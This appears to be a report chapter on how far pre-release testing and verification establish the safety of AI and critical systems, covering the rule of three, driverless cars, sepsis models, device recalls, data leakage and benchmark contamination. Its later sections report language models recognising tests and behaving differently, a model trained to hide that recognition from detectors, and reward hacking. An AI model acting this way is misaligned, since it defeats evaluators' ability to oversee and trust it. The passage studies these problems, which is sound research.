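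Suppose an AI system chooses insulin doses. The world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and the specification might allow dangerously low blood sugar no more than once in a million doses. The verifier could check each dose the system suggests against the world model and block any that it can't prove safe. This avoids having to verify a network with billions of parameters.

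Supporters of formal proof argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in a very capable system, which might meet situations no tester imagined or behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) add that finding a proof is difficult but checking one is easy. An untrusted AI could therefore write the proofs, and people would need to trust only a small, simple checker. In ordinary software, engineers have already proved that a compiler and the core of an operating system are correct.

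Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the sceptics' case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about a mathematical model, so it applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Nobody has a model of the human body, let alone of a society, accurate enough to prove that an action will do no serious harm. Even with a perfect model, a verifier would need more detailed measurements of the current situation than anyone can make. Dickson doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles soon.

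Supporters can answer that all engineering relies on imperfect models. Bridge designers assume heavier loads than they expect, and designers of an insulin system could likewise allow for a wide range of patient responses and have the system stop if a patient's readings fall outside it. This argument works well when a few measurable quantities determine what is safe and the system can stop safely. It is much weaker for an AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody can list all the ways advice might cause harm, and a model conservative enough to cover them would block nearly all advice.

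The prediction that AI will make verification easier already has some support. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 regular problems without a recorded wrong answer. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But other people had already stated those problems in a precise mathematical form. A faster verification program doesn't answer the sceptics' main objection, which is that nobody can do this for the harms that matter most.

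## How many failure-free tests are enough?

To show that a model fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests must be independent and typical of real use. Many companies could run that many, but the targets for critical systems in aircraft and cars are so strict that testing alone would take centuries or longer. Unlike formal proof, this kind of testing works for a model of any size, but it supports only a statistical claim.

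### The rule of three

If each use of a model fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, so passing them all is weak evidence that a model fails less often than that. Its chance of passing 30,000 in a row is 5%.

To find the 95% upper bound for any n, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

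(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large n, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has never seen a certain complication in 300 operations can't rule out a risk of 1%.

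If one test fails, the tester needs the chance of at most one failure to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.74/n. Each further failure adds to the number of tests:

| Failures seen | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

The tester has to decide before starting how many failures to allow. Someone who plans 30,000 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 47,000 gives a bad model two chances to pass. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

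A good model can also fail to qualify through bad luck. A model that fails once in 30,000 uses is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a model must fail no more than about once in 285,000 uses.

The rule gives a cautious upper limit, not a best estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits makes the result even more cautious. If ten parts of a system each pass 30,000 independent tests, adding their limits gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole system's failure rate. Treating the results as one set of evidence gives 1 in 10,000.

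### What critical systems have to achieve

Industries with dangerous products sort their systems into levels by how much harm a failure could do, and each level corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls these safety integrity levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) collects the rates for several industries. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three to them, assuming the developer tests one copy.

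| System | Tolerated failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, occasional use, level 1 | 1 in 10 uses | 30 uses |
| IEC 61508, occasional use, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
| Aviation, least critical | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours (4 months) |
| Cars, least critical | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| Cars, most critical | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
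| Aviation, most critical | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

Car engineers choose the level by judging how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could keep control. An airbag that inflates for no reason is assigned the highest level, while losing both rear lights is assigned the lowest. Automation tends to raise a system's level because there may be nobody ready to take over.

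Lohn admits that treating the levels as failure rates is a simplification. The American military standard and the main aircraft software standard both warn that engineers can't calculate a failure probability for software the way they do for hardware. He uses the rates only to show AI developers the scale of the task.

#### The accuracy of 0.99999997

A system that judges ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, or 36 million in 1,000 hours. To fail only once in that time, which is aviation's most lenient target, it needs an accuracy of

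1 − 1/36,000,000 ≈ 0.99999997

The target for the least critical car systems is 1,000 times stricter. In 2020 the best ImageNet classifiers had an accuracy in the upper 80s per cent, or the upper 90s if any of five guesses could count. Single-guess accuracy has hardly improved on this scale, as no model compared in *DINOv3* (2025) reached 90%. Even 99% accuracy would leave an error rate 360,000 times too high. Lohn concludes that AI's low reliability is a more immediate problem than the difficulty of testing it.

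His calculation is too strict for many products because it counts every misread image as a failure of the system. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it dozens of times and can ignore a single misreading. But if snow covers half the sign, the model may misread every photograph.

#### How accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs

People often call AI brittle, meaning that it works well within limits and breaks down outside them. Lohn tested this by altering 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked areas, each at ten strengths. He then ran five classifiers on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the changes grew stronger, though the pattern varied. Many small blocked patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area, and the classifiers that did well on darkened photographs weren't the ones that did well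 on noisy ones.

He found a similar pattern in published results for a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2. When people read texts aloud, it got 3% to 13% of words wrong, compared with 5% to 13% for human listeners on the same recordings. When speakers had various accents, the error rates were 8% to 23% for Deep Speech 2 and 5% to 22% for the listeners. With background noise, they were 22% to 43% and 12% to 31%.

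This is good evidence that some models don't fail suddenly, but the five classifiers were already old in 2020, and other kinds of model behave differently. For example, the robot controller π0 failed most of its tasks after the camera moved.

Where accuracy does fall gradually, a tester can estimate the overall failure rate by measuring it separately in each condition. Lohn suggests sorting conditions into levels, from familiar to very unfamiliar, and setting a target for each. The estimate also requires knowing how often each condition occurs:

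| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Rain | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Snow | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | – | 1.35% |

In this invented example, snow accounts for 1% of use but 15% of failures. If the product is sold where it snows 10% of the time, the failure rate there will be much higher.

### How far a driverless car must drive

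Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 crash deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to support three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
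|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The 275 million miles follow from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Showing a smaller improvement, such as 5% fewer deaths, would take 215 billion miles.

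Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a self-driving car is safe before release through test drives alone. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously, with 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries.

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis and has far more data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Waymo employees, covers driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the benchmark for human drivers.

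That distance is enough to compare injuries because the improvement is so large. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet with half the human injury rate needs to drive only about 16 million miles to show that it is safer. The distance is far too short to compare deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet that caused none would prove little. The result also comes only from the places where Waymo operated, which had very little snow.

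Some of the evidence that buyers and regulators want can therefore come only from cars already on the road. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), releasing imperfect cars early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash could provoke enough anger to stop the industry. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from San Francisco, where a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi dragged the pedestrian for several yards, and Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, partly because it handled the aftermath badly.

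Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand that driverless cars be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Requiring them to be 100 times safer would raise the test distance needed without a death from 275 million miles to 27.5 billion.

### Very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli had made the general argument for NASA more than 20 years earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

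Developers normally find faults, fix them and test again, and statistical models can predict how much more reliable the program will become. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rare. In data that Butler and Finelli used, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target, and finding the last fault to repair would take about 340,000 years.

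Testing can take less time if the system can process inputs faster than they arrive in normal use. A system that receives one input a day, but can process a test in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. Similarly, a computer can run an image classifier on stored photographs much faster than a car encounters road signs. But somebody has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take longer than running the test. For a classifier, that may mean paying people to label 100 million photographs.

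Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the limit in another way. Someone who knows nothing else about a program and has seen it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of another t hours without failure at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%.

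### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that every test is an independent, random draw from real use. A company might test its sign classifier on 30,000 video frames, 30 of each of 1,000 signs that a car passed. If the model always gets either all or none of a sign's frames right, the company has effectively run only 1,000 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Similarly, giving an agent the same task 30,000 times measures its consistency on that task but not how often it fails on others.

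Test conditions may also differ from those in use. If it snows during 2% of driving and the classifier misreads half of all signs in snow, it fails on at least 1% of signs overall. It could still pass 30,000 tests on photographs taken in summer. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testers must draw cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, not just try the system haphazardly. The people checking the answers must also be reliable. If they miss half of the model's errors, the upper bound doubles.

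Updating a model after testing can make the earlier results unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. If a developer finds one failure in 30,000 tests and retrains the model, rerunning the failed case is therefore not enough. Even repeating all 30,000 tests gives only weak evidence if the developer has used them to choose the new version. The safest course is to run a full set of new tests. Changes in the world after release can also make the old result unreliable, even if the model isn't updated.

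### Ways to need fewer tests

#### Redundant components

Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each answer, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, the system's failure rate is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If each program fails on one input in a million, the system fails on about three in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. A developer could test each program for a rate of one in a million and calculate the system's failure rate from that.

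Independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and tested them on a million inputs. They found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. For example, two classifiers might never fail on ordinary photographs but each misread a random 10% of snowy ones, which make up 1% of the total. Each then fails on 1 photograph in 1,000. Both fail on 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent overall.

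Redundancy is still useful, because even in this example a pair of classifiers is ten times more reliable than one. But the benefit depends on how often both fail together, and measuring a very low rate of joint failure takes as many tests as measuring an equally low failure rate in a single system. AI models may share more failures than ordinary programs if developers train them on similar data.

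#### Restricted operating conditions

A company can restrict its product to conditions where it works well. Lohn gives the example of keeping driverless cars to sunny, dry regions, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle on its own track, away from other traffic. Such restrictions help because the model is likely to fail less often, and because the tester can more easily collect cases that represent its use. They don't change the number of tests needed to prove a given failure rate.

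For the restriction to hold in practice, the system must recognise when it is leaving the permitted conditions and respond safely. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a fixed area, but a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger when snow starts unexpectedly.

#### Prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what engineers already had reason to believe. Suppose an engineer has examined a program's design and is 95% sure it has no faults. If it does have one, she expects it to fail once in 1,000 uses. A faulty program would have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so if this one passes them all, she should be about 99.7% sure it has no faults. The tests alone would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 1,000.

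Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method of this kind, called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. A maker of aircraft systems could therefore test for 10,000 hours before release to justify 100,000 hours of use in the first year. If nothing failed, that year's experience would justify a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the approach ethical, because the evidence from each stage is strong enough to justify the next.

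This approach is much weaker for AI models. The initial 95% comes from understanding the design in detail, which Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think is infeasible for large trained models. Image classifiers also nearly always make some errors, so it isn't reasonable to start by assuming that one makes none. The developer's past record doesn't add much confidence either. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a method that has succeeded in all of its first ten projects still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing in the next, which is far too high when the target is one in a billion.

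#### Simulation of rare events

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, which can concentrate on dangerous situations. If another car cuts in sharply once in 10,000 miles, a fleet would have to drive about 3 million miles to encounter this 300 times, while a simulator can produce 300 cut-ins in an afternoon. If the driverless car avoids a crash every time, the rule of three gives a crash rate below 1 in 100 cut-ins, or one crash from this cause per million miles.

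In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations at the right moments, then corrected the results for how often such situations occur in real traffic. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The calculation works only if the developer knows how often each situation occurs and the simulator is realistic. If cars actually cut in once in 1,000 miles, the million-mile figure falls to 100,000 miles. A simulator whose cameras never get dirty will miss the crashes that dirt causes, however many tests it runs. The result also leaves out situations that nobody thought to simulate, and only driving on real roads is likely to reveal them.

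## Do results obtained before release hold afterwards?

Only some results obtained before release hold afterwards, and the developer's own figures seldom show which ones will. The first sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, did much worse in outside tests than the company had reported. The company's second model did about as well as reported, after hospitals had tuned it on their own past patients.

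### External validation and the AUC

External validation tests a model on data from places or periods that its development data didn't cover. It can expose shortcuts that an ordinary held-out test misses, such as the mark on one hospital's X-rays in the pneumonia example.

Medical studies usually report the AUC, as studies of deepfake detectors do. For a sepsis model, it is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Suppose a model scores seven patients:

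| Patients | Scores |
|---|---|
| Developed sepsis | 9, 6, 3 |
| Did not | 7, 5, 2, 1 |

There are 12 ways to pair a patient from the top row with one from the bottom row. The 9 is higher than all four scores in the bottom row, the 6 is higher than three of them and the 3 is higher than two. That makes 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

The threshold at which the hospital sends an alert affects the workload of doctors and nurses but not the AUC. With a threshold of 6, the model catches two of the three sepsis patients (67% sensitivity), and two of its three alerts are right (67% precision). Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but leaves two patients undetected. *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends looking at sensitivity and precision at a realistic threshold as well as the AUC.

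### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, which calculates a score from a patient's records every 15 minutes. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

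Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

| | Number |
|---|---|
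| Hospital stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Cases of sepsis | 2,552 |
| Cases with an alert | 843 |
| Cases without an alert | 1,709 |

The model missed 67% of the cases, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Sending alerts for a random 18% of stays would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model was only slightly better than chance. It also identified 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases in which an alert could have helped most. There was one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

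#### Why the figures differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

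The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If the score rises an hour after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, it is right but too late to help. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two teams had defined sepsis differently. The failure was therefore partly in validation, because Epic had checked its model against a requirement that didn't match what hospitals needed.

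#### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to assess many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The choice of threshold explains some of the false alarms, but a higher one would have missed more cases than the 67% already missed, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC. The argument about tuning is stronger, as results for the later version suggest. Other hospitals besides Michigan also had poor results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and got an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range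 of AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some hospitals therefore did get the performance Epic had reported, but they could not know this without checking.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients, and reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the cases:

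| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Threshold needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The developer's figures held this time. The old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. But a hospital still couldn't have relied on another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases, assuming many of its patients with sepsis scored between 14 and 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth and most alerts in a healthy population are false.

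The number of alerts is still a problem, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

The AUCs may be slightly too high. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both and so be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates hardly changed after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

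### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which doesn't require a new trial on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the recall records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

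The odds of a recall (the chance of a recall divided by the chance of no recall) were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation as for validated devices, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. If 3% of validated devices were recalled, that ratio would mean about 8% of the others were. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers, although they come from public records.

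#### Why the link does not prove cause

Companies choose whether to run a clinical study, and devices with and without one differ in other ways. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been subject to a recall:

| Type of device | Number | Share with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study | 505 | 2.6% |
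| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Missing information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Before adjustment, devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But hardware made a bigger difference, perhaps because a scanner or an implant has more parts that can break. After adjusting for hardware and other features, a typical device's estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and both estimates were very uncertain. Ren and colleagues' statistical method shrinks uncertain effects, so the real difference could be larger.

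Other explanations are harder to measure. A company that skips clinical studies may also be careless in its manufacturing. Faults in a popular device are more likely to be found, which may be one reason publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's data but accounted for 92% of the recalls. A recall can also be a sign that a company monitors its products well.

The existence of a study also doesn't mean that it was a good one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those came with details of the study's design. The recall figures add only modest support for requiring clinical validation, and the best reason to require it is that it finds faults directly, as the Michigan study of the sepsis model did.

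### Data leakage

A model's score can be wrong even before anything changes in the outside world. One cause is data leakage, which occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during development, or when the model gets a clue that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, an antibiotic order can reveal that the doctor already suspects an infection.

Suppose a team tests a model on 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which are duplicates of training images. If the model gets all 300 right and 70% of the rest, it scores (300 + 490)/1,000, or 79%, but on new patients it will be right only 70% of the time.

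Leakage can also be subtle. A team studying a disease might search 10,000 genes for the 20 that best separate sick people from healthy ones, and only then divide the people into a training group and a test group. Because the team used the test group's data to choose the genes, some of the 20 will fit that group by luck. The model could then score well on the test even if none of the genes is related to the disease.

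Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 reviews that had found leakage errors in 329 papers across 17 fields, from medicine to computer security. The 329 include all 62 papers in the COVID-19 imaging review. The total on their website later rose to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't show how common leakage is across science, since reviewers tend to look where they expect trouble.

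Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars. Every paper that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better. None of the errors could be found by reading the papers, so a buyer who reads only a developer's report will probably miss leakage too.

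### Test questions that language models have already seen

Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. This form of data leakage, called contamination, is particularly hard to rule out because the training text is too large for anyone to read.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. Each problem comes from a real bug or request in one of 12 public software projects. The model reads the description and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI created this version of the test in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

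To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

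This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI gives no estimate in percentage points, though it reports evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen.

### Tests that mark right answers as wrong

OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

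| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One problem, for example, could be passed only by a fix that used the function name "get_annotation", which the description doesn't contain.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score above roughly 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the models' apparent remaining weakness was due to faults in the test. Faulty problems lower scores and contamination raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

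OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. A developer can find such faults before relying on a score, but it takes work. In this case, five engineers reviewed every task that an automatic filter had flagged.

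### Models that recognise a test

Language models can behave differently when their input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests before release can therefore underestimate failures, just as police who measure speed only from marked cars underestimate speeding because drivers slow down when they see them.

The usual way to measure it is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this is probably a test". Those remarks are becoming less informative. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models:

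| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The second row suggests that the newer model recognised more tests, even though the first row alone suggests fewer. But the second row relies on asking the model afterwards, which doesn't prove that it had recognised the test while working on it.

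#### What recognition does to a result

Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests. It misbehaves at rate t in those and at rate u in the others, where it behaves as it would with real users. The measured rate is then

a × t + (1 − a) × u

If the model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 45.5% of tests, the measured rate is 0.545%, a little over half the true rate. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. Running more tests doesn't help, because even 30,000 clean results would be no evidence about ordinary conversations if the model had recognised every test.

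Researchers disagree about how closely current models resemble this example. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite one on freely available reasoning models in which such changes had at most a small effect on the answers. In a third, the effect varied between models in both direction and size, so a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's alignment researchers write that awareness of being tested has already affected some evaluation results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make results meaningful outside the tested setting. But he also saw fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

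#### Looking inside the model

If a model no longer mentions that it has recognised a test, researchers might still detect the recognition in its internal calculations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six freely available models all distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their layers. However, this finding is about differences between groups of prompts, and an evaluator needs to know whether the model recognised one particular test.

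Donnelly and colleagues checked whether detection methods can identify when a model has classified a prompt as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it made that classification, and to leave all mention of testing out of its reasoning. They tried three families of detection methods that had no information about the symbol, and none could reliably predict when it would appear.

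The trained model included the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 14.8% of its answers to real users' conversations. So it mostly used the symbol for questions that looked like an exam. The HarmBench rate may understate how often ordinary models recognise safety tests, because before this training the same model mentioned a test in its reasoning on about 14% of the HarmBench requests.

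### Predictions that came true

Pre-release results can be useful even for language models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI employees, describe a method that avoids most of the cues that give a test away:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
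2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to count how many of the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. Repeat the count on real conversations after release, and compare.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to several models in the GPT-5 series. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers only some of the 20 kinds. On those kinds, the usual test was right 54% of the time and the new method 92%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Models also showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use.

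The predictions for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. But overall they were only about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds. Among the 11 kinds whose rates really changed, it was closer for 8.

The simulation's least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, no prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than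 a factor of about 2.5.

The same automatic graders counted misbehaviour before and after release, so anything they missed would be absent from both counts and the prediction would still seem accurate. The main results also leave out business customers and programmers who connect to the models directly. Within those limits, this is better evidence than most developers have that their tests predict behaviour after release.

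Results for some simpler models have also held up. Besides its second sepsis model, Epic has one that predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 for this model, and the pooled AUC from outside studies was 0.70.

### Several sites and silent trials

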